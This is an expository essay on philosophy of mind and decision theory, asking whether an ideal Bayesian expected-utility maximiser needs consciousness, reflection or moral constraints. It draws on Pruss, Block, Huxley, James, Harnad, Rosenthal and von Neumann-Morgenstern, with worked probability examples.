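# Whether an ideal expected-utility maximiser requires consciousness, reflection or moral constraints

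## The perfect Bayesian agent and what it is said not to need

A perfect Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker. It assigns a probability to everything it might be unsure of, revises those probabilities without error whenever it learns something, and always takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on probability appeared in 1763. No such agent exists, but theorists use it as a standard for real ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions its use in game theory, to assess strategy, and in formal epistemology, to assess how well opinions fit the evidence. Expected utility theory, the part of the ideal that concerns choice, is still the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's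 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though critics have challenged it over infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

Human beings fall short of the standard when they forget things, get sums wrong or overlook options. They also have features that the standard leaves out. They feel pain, see colours and think about their own thinking, and many of them refuse to do certain things whatever the gain. The philosopher Alexander Pruss asked in a blog post, *Why do we need consciousness?* (4 November 2015), why evolved creatures should have such features if an ideal agent can do without them.

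### Pruss's argument

The agent that Pruss describes has four parts: a database of probability assignments, a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score), an input system and an output system. Inputs change the probabilities according to simple rules. The agent then computes which of its possible outputs has the highest expected utility, and produces that output. If several tie, it can take whichever comes first in lexicographic order. With this tie rule, the probabilities and utilities fully determine what the agent does, so it has nothing left to decide.

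Pruss claims that this agent has no need of consciousness, freedom, reflection or moral constraints. He also claims that, apart perhaps from some contrived cases, it is "as good as one can hope to get" at maximising the expected utility of a fixed utility function. Adding consciousness or the others would not make it better at this task.

He then asks why, if entirely unguided evolution produced us, it did not produce just a database of probabilities, a utility function that maximises reproductive potential, and finely honed inputs and outputs. Biologists and philosophers still consider the part of this question about consciousness unsettled, and Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) call it central in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*.

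Pruss guesses that the extra features might compensate for our not being perfect Bayesian agents. They might allow a lossy compression of the database, so that a creature keeps a rough summary of its probabilities instead of the full set. Or they might supply heuristics, quick rules that usually give a good enough answer, where full optimisation is out of reach. He sees this as a research programme and thinks that some reflection and some moral constraints would fit into it. He doubts that consciousness would, and thinks it points to a utility function one would not expect from unguided evolution, perhaps one in which contemplation is a highest good. The post lists freedom among the extra features but does not discuss it further.

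The post makes this case in four short paragraphs, so it leaves much unargued. The twenty comments below it, many by Pruss, supply some of the missing arguments.

### A forager and a berry

A small example shows what the four parts do. A forager finds a berry and gives a probability of 0.7 to its being safe and 0.3 to its being poisonous. Eating a safe berry is worth +10 to the forager, eating a poisonous one −20, and walking away 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

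EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. For eating the berry this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1. That beats 0, so the forager starts to eat.

The first nibble, which we assume is harmless by itself, tastes bitter. Safe berries of this kind taste bitter with probability 0.2 and poisonous ones with probability 0.8. The forager now conditionalises, which means it replaces its old probabilities with its old probabilities conditional on the bitter taste. Before the nibble, its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 were divided among four possibilities as follows.

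| | bitter | not bitter |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| poisonous | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps one can do by hand. The bitter taste rules out the right-hand column, so both of its entries drop to zero. The two remaining entries add up to 0.38, and dividing each by 0.38 makes them sum to 1 while keeping their ratio the same. The probability that the berry is safe is now 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. Eating the rest has an expected utility of 0.37 × 10 + 0.63 × (−20), or about −9, so the forager stops.

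The same table also produces behaviour that looks like curiosity. If the berry had not tasted bitter, the probability of safety would have risen to about 0.90 and eating would have been worth about +7. A forager that can taste the berry first without losing any utility can therefore expect about 4.4, against 1 for eating it untested. So it will test before it eats, without needing a separate urge to explore.

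None of these steps involves feeling, self-assessment or duty. "Bitter" labels an input that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and a chemical sensor with two settings would work as well as a tongue. The forager never checks whether 0.7 was a sensible starting figure or whether the berry belongs to someone else.

A utility function does not by itself introduce valence, the psychologists' term for pleasantness or unpleasantness, even when it includes negative numbers such as the −20 in the example. For the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, utility did measure pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, usually take it to measure preference: to say that one outcome has more utility than another is just to say that the agent prefers it. They also treat the scale as having no fixed zero. If we add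 100 to every number in the example, all the utilities become positive, but the forager eats, tastes and stops exactly as before. Felt states seem to differ, since a pain is unpleasant in itself and not only by comparison with something nicer.

### How good is the best?

Pruss's claim that nothing does better is nearly a truism about choice, because an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility cannot have missed one with higher expected utility. For belief, the claim needs a proof. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, argue that conditionalisation maximises expected epistemic utility, a score for how good one's probabilities are as opinions about the world. An agent that cares about holding good opinions thus has no reason, by its own standards, to plan on any other rule.

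However, the forager's choice is best only by its own lights. The berry it abandons is safe in about 37 cases out of 100, and in those cases it has thrown away a meal. More seriously, the two rules do not determine the 0.7 it started with. Bayesians call this the problem of the priors, a prior being the probabilities one has before the new evidence arrives. Someone who has seen a hundred black ravens and no others would normally expect the next one to be black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether conditionalisation yields that expectation depends entirely on the prior, and some coherent priors yield the opposite. An agent could therefore update and maximise without error and still starve. This matters for the comparison with evolution because selection would have to supply good priors as well as the machinery for applying the rules. A commenter on Pruss's post, writing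 as Angra Mainyu, asked how evolution could build such a database without all the other things.

Pruss tentatively gives Newcomb's problem as an example of a contrived case. A highly accurate predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. In evidential decision theory, P_A(o) is an ordinary conditional probability. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the theory favours doing that. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can cause, and it favours taking both boxes because their contents are already settled. Pruss says that the choice between the theories does not matter for his argument. This is true in the berry case, because eating a berry has no bearing on whether it was poisonous.

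One commenter objected that people do predict one another, so such cases arise in ordinary life. Pruss replied that imperfect prediction seems to him a different matter, clearly one for causal decision theory, and added that it would be really interesting if prediction turned out to be what made consciousness useful in evolution. The objection has some force, because "as good as one can hope to get" holds for an agent whose surroundings respond to what it does, but a different sort of agent may do better where others respond to what sort of agent it is.

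### Which consciousness, which reflection, which constraints?

Each word on Pruss's list has several meanings, and "consciousness" is the most ambiguous. The philosopher Ned Block, in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state, as with pain or seeing red. A state is access conscious if its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not treat speech as essential, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

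Experience and access normally occur together, so Block uses unusual cases to distinguish them. In one, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his account, you experienced the noise all along, but it became available to your reasoning only at noon. His case of access without experience is based on blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when pressed to guess they can reliably tell, for example, a horizontal line from a vertical one. Block imagines a "superblindsight" patient who learns to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge of a line pops into his thoughts without any visual experience. There are apparently no such patients, so the case shows only that access without experience is conceivable.

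Several writers had used real blindsight to argue for a function of consciousness. The patients are not conscious of the stimulus and also fail to use the information in reasoning and spontaneous action, so these writers concluded that consciousness makes information usable. Block objects that the patients lack access as well as experience. Access consists in making information usable, so the argument credits experience with a function that belongs to access. He says experience may still have that function, but the argument does not establish it.

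Pruss's agent has plenty of access consciousness, since every input can alter its whole database and any part of the database can affect its next choice. His claim about consciousness and the evolutionary puzzle are therefore plausible only for phenomenal consciousness. In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) see no special difficulty in explaining the adaptive value of access consciousness, since by definition it contributes to what a cognitive system does. The comments on Pruss's post support this. Heath White proposed that the conscious mind evolved as a reflective check on fast unconscious heuristics, but admitted he was not sure this explained the conscious part of consciousness. Pruss agreed with both the proposal and the doubt.

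Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, allows that phenomenal and access consciousness, though distinct concepts, may be the same thing in the brain, just as water and H2O are the same substance.

Reflection, in the broad sense of representing and assessing one's own beliefs, reasoning or aims, also comes in several kinds. Block distinguishes monitoring, in which a system keeps track of its own states, from self-consciousness, which requires a concept of oneself and the ability to think with it. Monitoring is simple enough that laptops do it. Self-consciousness is rarer, and the usual evidence for it in animals is that chimpanzees who see a painted spot on their faces in a mirror try to wipe it off. People who tell someone to reflect before acting mean something a little different from either: that the person should check the reasoning, consider whether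 to go on thinking, and perhaps reconsider the aim.

An ideal agent doesn't need to check its reasoning because, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, whatever follows from its evidence already has probability 1. If two such agents played chess, caring only about winning, they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move. The need to think about itself is harder to rule out. To compute P_A(o), the agent has to represent at least its own options, and decision theorists disagree on whether a deliberating agent should also assign probabilities to what it is about to do. Pruss has since shifted slightly on self-consciousness, tentatively suggesting in an August 2025 post that it might be more closely tied to agency than is immediately obvious (Pruss 2025).

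An expected-utility maximiser can have moral aims, since nothing in the formalism makes it selfish. Yudkowsky and alexei write in *Expected utility agent* that its utilities can express "selfishness, altruism, or paperclips", and a forager that places a high value on its neighbours' meals is as good a Bayesian as one that does not. A moral constraint, by contrast, is a rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring about more of what the agent values. For an agent that already maximises, adding such a rule can only remove options, and the best remaining option is never better than the best of the original ones.

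An agent may also follow some rules because doing so usually gives better results, and these rules act like constraints in everyday decisions without conflicting with maximisation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that one can write a rule into the utility function by giving value to obeying orders or to carrying out a plan once made. It is disputed whether such a value counts as a constraint, since a large enough gain could outweigh it. Pruss allows that some moral constraints compensate for our limits. He does not say which kind he means, but rules that usually give better results fit his remark best.

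### Four meanings of "requires"

The claim that an ideal agent does not require consciousness can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The claim that the agent does not need consciousness can be a point about definition. The description of the agent lists four parts, and experience is not among them, so something could meet the description without having experience. This is true, and it holds equally for reflection and moral constraints, but it settles little, because a definition can omit something that every real instance has, as the definition of an engine omits waste heat.

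The claim can also be about performance, meaning that no added feature would raise the agent's expected utility. With the exceptions already noted, this is true too, and it is the strongest claim the mathematics supports. It applies only to an agent that is already perfect. A forager that cannot memorise the full table may do better with a rule of thumb or a habit of double-checking.

A stronger claim is that a physical system needs no consciousness to carry out the task, or as much of it as a finite system can manage with limited computing power. But experience might accompany any information processing of the right kind, just as every heat engine gives off waste heat whether or not its definition mentions it. One commenter told Pruss that materialists would say this, and would expect even a perfect Bayesian agent to be conscious. Pruss answered that a Bayesian spam filter, which sorts mail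 by updating probabilities, would then be conscious too, and it is not. This reply is effective against anyone who thinks Bayesian updating is enough for experience, but much weaker against someone who ties experience to complexity or to a particular kind of organisation that a spam filter lacks.

Some theorists go further and hold that certain mental processes require consciousness in any system. The opposite view, conscious inessentialism, is that any intelligent activity we perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness. Its extreme form allows for zombies, imagined beings that behave as we do but have no experience. Blackmore and Troscianko think that belief in zombies leads to an impasse. Robinson and colleagues side with inessentialism, at least for mental functions, because people do a great deal unconsciously and machines already perform many mental functions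 without appearing to be conscious.

The last meaning is about what evolution could reach. Selection modifies existing organisms and, as Angra Mainyu put it to Pruss, tends to optimise locally, not globally. Complex brains consist of subsystems that sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, and there may be no series of small, useful changes that leads from such a brain to a clean database and a single utility function. A feature could then be indispensable only to creatures with our ancestry. Robinson and colleagues compare this to DNA, which organisms on Earth need in order to reproduce, although some other chemistry might have worked. Block similarly describes a hydraulic computer, which stops without its water even if an electrical machine could run the same computations without any. But a feature that selection could not avoid may still do nothing. The blind spot in the human eye is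 a by-product of the way the optic nerve leaves the retina, and Robinson and colleagues argue that experience may also be a by-product, or an accident.

Pruss's two claims concern definition and performance. His surprise at the outcome of evolution depends on the other two meanings, because our being conscious is surprising only if creatures like us could have managed without consciousness. Evolutionary reasoning alone may not settle whether they could; de Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, argue against approaches to consciousness that put evolution first. The answer depends in part on whether a brain like ours could work as it does without experience. Angra Mainyu thought this extremely improbable in our universe, but Pruss replied that it didn't sound improbable to him.

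## 1874 to 2008: whether experience affects behaviour

The biologist Thomas Huxley, in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), held that processes in the brain produce feelings, but that feelings have no effect on what the body does. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. It makes Pruss's puzzle harder, because natural selection favours organisms for what they do, so it cannot favour feelings that don't affect behaviour.

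### Huxley's steam whistle

Huxley relied on cases in which complicated behaviour seemed to go on without consciousness. One was a frog that had lost part of its brain but could still hop, swim and avoid a book in its way. Another was F., a patient of a Dr Mesnet. In one of his abnormal states, F. was writing a letter on the top sheet of a pile of paper. Whenever someone pulled the sheet away, he carried on from the same point on the next one, until the fifth sheet held only his signature. He then moved his lips as if rereading the letter and wrote corrections on that sheet where the missing words would have been. He could roll and light a cigarette, but he ignored a lighted match that someone else held before his eyes.

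Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious. The case is weak evidence, because a man who corrects words from memory may well be experiencing something. Even if F. felt nothing, his letter shows only what one brain could do in an unusual state, not what experience does for the rest of us.

Descartes thought that animals feel nothing. Huxley disagreed, because complex things in nature seldom appear without simpler forms before them, and because animals have a less developed version of the part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend. Anyone who sticks a pin into himself can confirm that a change in the nerves leads to a sensation, but Huxley saw no evidence that sensations in turn affect the muscles. He compared an animal's consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which sounds while the engine works but has no influence on its machinery. As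 far as he could judge, the same was true of people. On his account, what we call an act of will is a sign of the brain state that causes a movement, and does not itself cause the movement.

A real steam whistle uses a little steam that could have driven the wheels. Huxley's analogy requires a by-product that takes nothing from the engine, and it is hard to think of a machine that has one.

### James's reply

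The psychologist and philosopher William James had once leaned the same way. In 1869, as a medical student, he began an essay complaining that nearly everyone who wrote about the brain included feelings in what should have been a purely physical explanation. He abandoned it when he realised he had no proof, and later decided that what proof there was favoured the other side. *Are We Automata?* (1879) argued that feelings do affect behaviour, and James revised the argument for the fifth chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

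James first tried to show that general considerations cannot settle whether experience affects behaviour. Huxley had argued that since a frog's spinal cord acts sensibly without feeling, the human brain may do the same. G. H. Lewes had argued from the same facts that since feeling guides the human brain, some dim feeling must guide the cord. James thought the two sides could go on using these arguments against each other for ever. Another writer had challenged anyone to imagine "the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together". James answered that since Hume it had been just as hard to imagine anything binding them together.

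James looked for circumstantial evidence, asking whether consciousness turns up where one would expect to find a useful organ. In one argument, he contrasted a frog without its cerebral hemispheres, which predictably croaks once for each pinch under the arms, with a human brain, which reacts to very slight differences in its surroundings. He inferred that the human brain must be unstable, as likely to do something crazy as something sane, and compared its performances to throws of dice. Consciousness would load the dice by strengthening the nerve currents that serve the animal's ends and damping the others. This fitted, he thought, with the observation that we are most intensely conscious when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and barely conscious of what we do from habit.

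This argument now looks weak. In Pruss's agent, the utility function biases the choice of actions without any need for feeling. James conceded at the end of the 1879 article that better knowledge might show that an unstable brain is compatible with actions that are appropriate on average. A defender of Huxley could also easily answer the point about hesitation by saying that hesitating is a distinctive brain process and vivid feeling is its by-product.

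James's argument about pleasure and pain is much better. Starvation, suffocation, burns, wounds and poison are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Herbert Spencer had already suggested that natural selection explains this pattern. An animal whose enjoyment of suffocation led it to keep its head under water would live, James wrote, for "four or five minutes". If feelings affect behaviour, selection will remove creatures whose feelings lead them into harm. Otherwise, selection cannot act on feelings, and James saw no reason why burning should not give "thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony.

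James gives no figures, but his reasoning can be expressed as a comparison of likelihoods. In an example with ten kinds of experience that matter for survival, each could have been either pleasant or unpleasant. We then compare how probable it is that all the beneficial ones are pleasant and all the harmful ones unpleasant if experience affects behaviour, and if it does not.

| Hypothesis | Probability of each match | Probability of ten matches |
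|---|---|---|
| Feelings act, and selection has sorted them perfectly | 1 | 1 |
| Feelings act, and selection gets nine in ten right | 0.9 | about 0.35 |
| Feelings do nothing, and chance pairs them with benefit or harm | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 |

Ten matches are about 357 times as probable under even the less tidy of the two hypotheses in which feelings affect behaviour as they are under chance pairing. Someone who initially gave that hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, and gave chance pairing the rest, would have to raise that probability to about one in four.

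The calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that the ten pairings are independent. Burns, wounds and inflammation all damage tissue, and whatever makes one of them hurt may make all of them hurt. If only three of the pairings are independent, the ratio falls from 357 to about 6. The pattern also has exceptions. James mentions drunkenness, which is harmful but which many people enjoy. He replies that the exceptions concern experiences that are either not vital or not universal. Borrowing a remark from the physiologist Fick, he says that if the rivers ran with alcohol, either we would all hate it by now or our nerves would be able to tolerate it.

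### By-products, laws and identities

A century later, the philosopher Frank Jackson defended something close to Huxley's position in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the hurtfulness of a pain. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises his answer to the evolutionary objection. Polar bears evolved heavy coats because warm coats happen to be heavy, not because selection favoured the weight. Qualia may likewise be a by-product of brain processes that help an animal survive. One might object that such qualia do nothing and explain nothing. According to SIUE's *Jackson*, a set of teaching notes, he replied that evolution equipped us to understand what matters to our survival, so it is no surprise if we cannot understand why qualia exist.

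The bear's coat helps to explain how a useless feeling could exist, but James had asked why feelings match benefits and harms. A warm coat is heavy because the thick fur that traps air also has weight. We have no similar explanation for why the process that registers a burn should come with pain instead of, say, the taste of mint.

The coat also differs from an epiphenomenon because it has effects. The bear uses energy to carry the coat's weight, and natural selection would presumably make it lighter if that did not also make it less warm. A by-product in the biologist's sense can be a burden or become useful later, but feelings as Huxley described them can be neither because they have no effects.

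An epiphenomenalist can explain the match by appealing to laws of nature. Suppose fixed laws tie each type of brain process to one type of feeling, much as the temperature of hot iron fixes the colour of its glow. These laws, rather than chance, would then determine which feelings accompany which events, contrary to the assumption in the last row of the table. Selection favours the brain process that gets an animal away from fire, pain accompanies that process by law, and every descendant that inherits the process also feels the pain. If those are the laws, the probability of ten matches is 1, as it is on James's view, so the matches don't support his view over epiphenomenalism.

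This works only if the laws pair feelings with the matching processes. A law that attached delight to the same process would have been just as fixed, and if we treat every assignment of feelings to processes as equally likely, the probability of getting this one is again 1 in 1,024. The epiphenomenalist does better with fewer laws. If a single law makes processes of avoidance unpleasant and processes of approach pleasant, the only alternative is the reverse law, and the probability of a match is a half.

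James considered an objection of this sort in a footnote to the 1879 article. He conceded that blocking a nervous discharge is always disagreeable, so a defender of Huxley could say that the agony of suffocation is just a symptom of the blockage. He answered that this might be true of breathing but not of hunger or of acts over which we hesitate. His answer is reasonable, but the objector could still look for a more general law. Some philosophers have since asked why the laws should match feelings to behaviour at all, and the argument from psychophysical harmony, a recent argument for design, starts from this question.

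James's own hypothesis also depends on an unstated law that pain repels and pleasure attracts. If feelings affected behaviour but pain drew an animal towards its source and pleasure drove it away, selection would favour animals that found food agonising and fire delightful, because those animals would eat and would avoid fires. Their feelings would affect behaviour, as James supposes, but all ten would be the wrong way round. To get a probability of 1, or even 0.9, he has to assume both that feelings affect behaviour and that pain repels.

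Most people will grant the extra assumption, since it is hard to make sense of a pain that attracts simply by being painful. But a follower of Huxley may find it equally natural that recoiling from a fire should feel bad. If we allow James a natural link from feeling to behaviour but deny the epiphenomenalist one from behaviour to feeling, the comparison is unfair. James's argument rules out a random pairing of feelings and behaviour, but it gives much less support to the claim that feelings affect behaviour.

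Identity theorists avoid the choice between these two positions by holding that a pain is a certain process in the brain, as water is H2O, so the pain has whatever effects the process has. *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) recommends a version in which experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour. The paper notes that this would explain why the structure of experience parallels the organisation of the brain. It would also explain James's pattern, because a state that did not push the animal away from harm would lack the function that makes a state a pain. Identifying pain with a type of nerve activity, whatever its function, explains less. One can still ask why that activity hurts, and the only reply is that identities need no further explanation.

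Turzynski (2017) makes a related argument in *The Evolutionary Function of Consciousness and Fregean Representationalism*. She says an "intuition of contingency" has led philosophers to treat experience as a separate extra. She argues that experience is a process our other cognitive functions need, which is how it can benefit whoever has it.

Jackson eventually gave up his own argument for qualia, which imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red, and who seems to learn something new when she does. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he came to think that the argument fails because, in our world, one could in principle deduce the redness of red things from enough physical facts. His change of mind removes one of the main reasons for believing epiphenomenalism, though it does not refute it.

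### What could be done without experience

Experience seems easy to separate in thought from anything in the brain, which is odd if the two are identical. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) take this apparent separability seriously and defend conscious inessentialism, the claim that any kind of intelligent activity could in principle occur without experience. Flanagan had introduced the term a few years earlier. They think the claim makes the evolution of consciousness at least as hard to explain as the better-known problem of how a brain could produce experience.

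The possibility of the same behaviour without experience undercuts proposals about what consciousness is for. Flanagan and Polger go through four of them. One holds that a brain doing many things at once needs a narrow stream of consciousness to pass only the most important information to its control centre. They reply that this explains why the brain should select information but not why anyone should experience what gets through. Sensors for heat or loss of blood could trigger the right movements without pain, so pain's apparent usefulness as an alarm doesn't explain why it hurts. They borrow Daniel Dennett's question of why pain could not be just a loud bell in the mind's ear.

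The need to reproduce may not explain why animals would consciously feel lust. A male luna moth flies for miles towards a female when it picks up her scent, and it is unclear what the moth would gain by experiencing the smell rather than merely detecting it. The remaining proposal is that experience lets a creature learn the peculiarities of its own surroundings, which inborn reflexes could not cover. Flanagan and Polger reply that people learn a good deal unconsciously and that computers learn too.

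In each of these replies, Flanagan and Polger take a useful job that someone has proposed for experience and describe a way of doing it without experience. This is a good way to test whether the job requires experience in every possible creature, but a poor way to find out what experience does in us, as they acknowledge. They suspect that in human beings consciousness does help learning and influence behaviour. They say their stories are about "how we might have worked", and they quote Flanagan's earlier warning that what is inessential to intelligent life in general may still be essential to our type of it.

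They mention artificial hearts for another purpose, but the example is useful here. Engineers can build a pump without muscle, but this does not show that the heart does nothing, or that selection did not shape it for pumping. Likewise, if conscious inessentialism is true only in principle, it leaves open whether experience does anything in us.

Flanagan and Polger wrote their paper in reply to Todd Moody, who had imagined a planet where zombies evolved on their own. Moody thought their language would show that they were zombies, because beings without experience would never invent words such as "dream". Flanagan and Polger describe how they might. The zombies recharge at night, and their speech centres sometimes stay active. In the morning they report what the speech centres produced, find the reports useful for predicting how their companions will behave, and call them dreams. Flanagan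 and Polger admit that this history is extremely implausible. They claim only that it is possible in principle, meaning that neither logic nor the known laws of nature rule it out.

That is a rather weak sort of possibility for a question about evolution. Selection can only act on variations that occur, so to explain why we are not zombies, we would need to know whether unconscious rivals of our ancestors were ever likely to appear. Flanagan and Polger raise this question and leave it open.

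### Can selection tell the difference?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks it is a mistake to look for an adaptive function of consciousness. In *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* (2000), he challenges anyone who proposes one to state the advantage of doing something consciously and describe the internal mechanism that does it. He then asks them to explain how the advantage would disappear if exactly the same mechanism did exactly the same thing unconsciously.

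Harnad's main example is the pain of an injured leg, which seems useful because it makes an animal spare the leg and avoid whatever caused the injury. He argues that any full account of this behaviour will include mechanisms that detect the damage, change the animal's gait and store the lesson. If these all work as before without the pain, the leg heals just as well. He makes the same argument about attention, fear, memory and inference, and concludes that "a difference that makes no functional difference is not an adaptive difference."

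Harnad adds a scale of resemblance that starts from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its performance can pass for a person's. At the level he calls T2, a candidate could be our pen-pal for a lifetime without our noticing anything odd. At T3 it is a robot that can also do everything we do with objects and people. At T4 it matches us down to the molecules of the nervous system. He thinks natural selection works at about T3, because a brain affects survival through what it enables the body to do. Selection would therefore not favour either of two creatures with the same abilities, whatever was going on inside them.

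That is too strong, because brains use energy. If one of two equally capable brains needed half the energy, selection would favour it. Harnad partly allows for this when he says that selection can act on physiological differences that affect survival. This matters for Pruss's question, because he guessed that the extra features make up for limits on what a creature can store and compute. Selection could favour a feeling if it were part of a way to do something with fewer resources than an unfeeling creature would need to do the same thing.

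The challenge is harder to meet when the mechanism is held fixed, and whether it is fair depends on what one thinks experience is. James would have rejected it because he thought the feeling was one of the causes, so a mechanism without it would be a different mechanism. Harnad rejects James's view, arguing that separate mental forces would put the conservation laws of physics at risk. An identity theorist would reject the challenge because, on that view, the pain is the process that makes the animal spare its leg. Asking to keep the process but remove the pain would then make no more sense than asking to keep every movement of a beating heart but remove the heartbeat.

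Stated carefully, Harnad's conclusion is that consciousness has no adaptive function "over and above" those of the processes on which it depends. Identity theorists can accept this but deny that experience is therefore useless, because they hold that experience is the underlying process and so has all of its functions.

### Thoughts that happen to be conscious

Some mental states seem able to occur with or without consciousness, so the comparison can use real cases rather than imagined ones. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, distinguishes a creature's being conscious from its mental states' being conscious. A person who is awake and aware of her surroundings plainly functions better than one who is not. It is less clear what she gains when one of her thoughts is conscious, rather than occurring and having its effects without her noticing.

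The distinction is part of David Rosenthal's general theory, on which a mental state is conscious when one is aware of oneself as being in it. A belief can lead to an inference, and a desire to an action, whether or not the person is also aware of having them, so most of their effects do not depend on their being conscious. Studies of priming, in which a stimulus that people do not consciously notice changes how they respond to the next one, support this. Rosenthal later summarised the paper's conclusion that there is little reason to think such states become more useful by being conscious, and that adaptation therefore cannot explain why they so often are. He proposed instead that their being conscious is a by-product of other useful psychological developments, some of them involving language (Rosenthal and Harnad, 2012).

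This fits Pruss's agent closely, since its probabilities function as beliefs and its utilities as desires. If Rosenthal is right, consciousness adds little to the usefulness of either kind of state, even in humans. But his argument covers only states such as thoughts and desires, and not the sensations on which James's case rests. A person can easily hold a belief for years without being aware of it, but agony that nobody feels is much harder to imagine, and one may reasonably doubt that Rosenthal's conclusion extends to it.

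His argument also assumes a particular theory of what makes a state conscious. Someone who thinks a state becomes conscious when the rest of the mind can use it means something close to access consciousness, and will not accept that becoming conscious adds little.

### Zombies and evolved brains

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for two different imaginary beings. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* defines a zombie as physically identical to a conscious being but not conscious at all. Flanagan and Polger mostly mean a being that behaves like us but may be made of something else.

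Many philosophers find a physical duplicate of a person without experience conceivable. This may show that "pain" and the name of any brain process are different concepts, but two concepts can pick out one thing. Flanagan and Polger note that anyone who thinks mental states are brain states will deny that two brains could be in exactly the same state with only one of them conscious. Even if such duplicates are possible, they belong to worlds with different laws. Huxley thought that brain processes cause feelings, so on his view any animal with our brain and our laws of nature would feel what we feel. Unfeeling duplicates of brains were therefore never available to natural selection on Earth, and its failure to favour them needs no explanation.

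A being that behaves as we do but has different machinery is a more relevant rival, because nature might conceivably have produced one. Its possibility would show that behaviour like ours does not require experience, but not that anyone could remove experience from a human brain without changing the person's behaviour.

Fitch and colleagues argue that if experience has any function that nothing else performs, zombies are impossible, since a creature without experience would lack that function and the behaviour that depends on it. If an animal has to feel the pain of a burn to learn to avoid the place where it happened, an animal that merely recoiled would go back and get burnt again. The argument holds for a being that has all our circuitry except for whatever depends on experience. But a differently built creature might learn the same lesson by other means, so experience can have a function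 in us even if conscious inessentialism is true. Finding out whether it does means comparing what real brains can do with and without experience, as researchers have tried to do in studies of blindsight and in more recent functional proposals.

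## 1926 to 1954: the rational agent defined by its choices

Harnad thought natural selection would not favour either of two creatures with the same abilities, whatever went on inside them. The founders of modern decision theory treated rationality similarly. Between 1926 and 1954 they worked out how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, which they took its choices to reveal. Their theory therefore covers anything that chooses in the right pattern, however it works inside. Pruss's agent comes from this tradition, and what his argument proves depends partly on whether the database and the utility function are real parts of the agent or just a way of describing its choices.

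### Utilities from choices

At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists known as ordinalists doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn the order of her preferences, but utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that order no better than 100, 0 and −8. *Preference*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains that this threatened expected utility theory because expected utility is an average, which depends on the sizes of the numbers. If those sizes are arbitrary, it is often arbitrary which act has the highest expected utility.

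The philosopher Frank Ramsey solved the problem in a 1926 essay called *Truth and Probability* by looking at choices that involve chance. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

Suppose we can observe the choices of the forager from the berry example, but not the numbers inside it. It prefers a safe berry to no berry, and no berry to a poisonous one. We give the safe berry a utility of 1 and the poisonous one a utility of 0, which is as arbitrary as marking the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100. We then offer the forager a choice between no berry and a lottery that yields a safe berry with a known probability and a poisonous one otherwise, and adjust the probability until it is indifferent. If this happens at 2/3, getting no berry has a utility of 2/3. Multiplying all three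 utilities by 30 and subtracting 20 gives 10, 0 and −20, the utilities in the original example.

### The axioms and the theorem

The method works only if the agent's preferences fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions that they have to meet, and *Preference* lists five:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
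- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some lottery between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other lottery between A and C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then swapping B for A as one prize in a lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.
- Reduction: only the final chances of the prizes matter, not how many stages the lottery has.

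We can easily imagine people who violate these conditions. In the chapter's example, Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to be circular. Someone violates continuity if they prefer £10 to £1 and £1 to death, but would not accept even the slightest risk of death to get £10 instead of £1.

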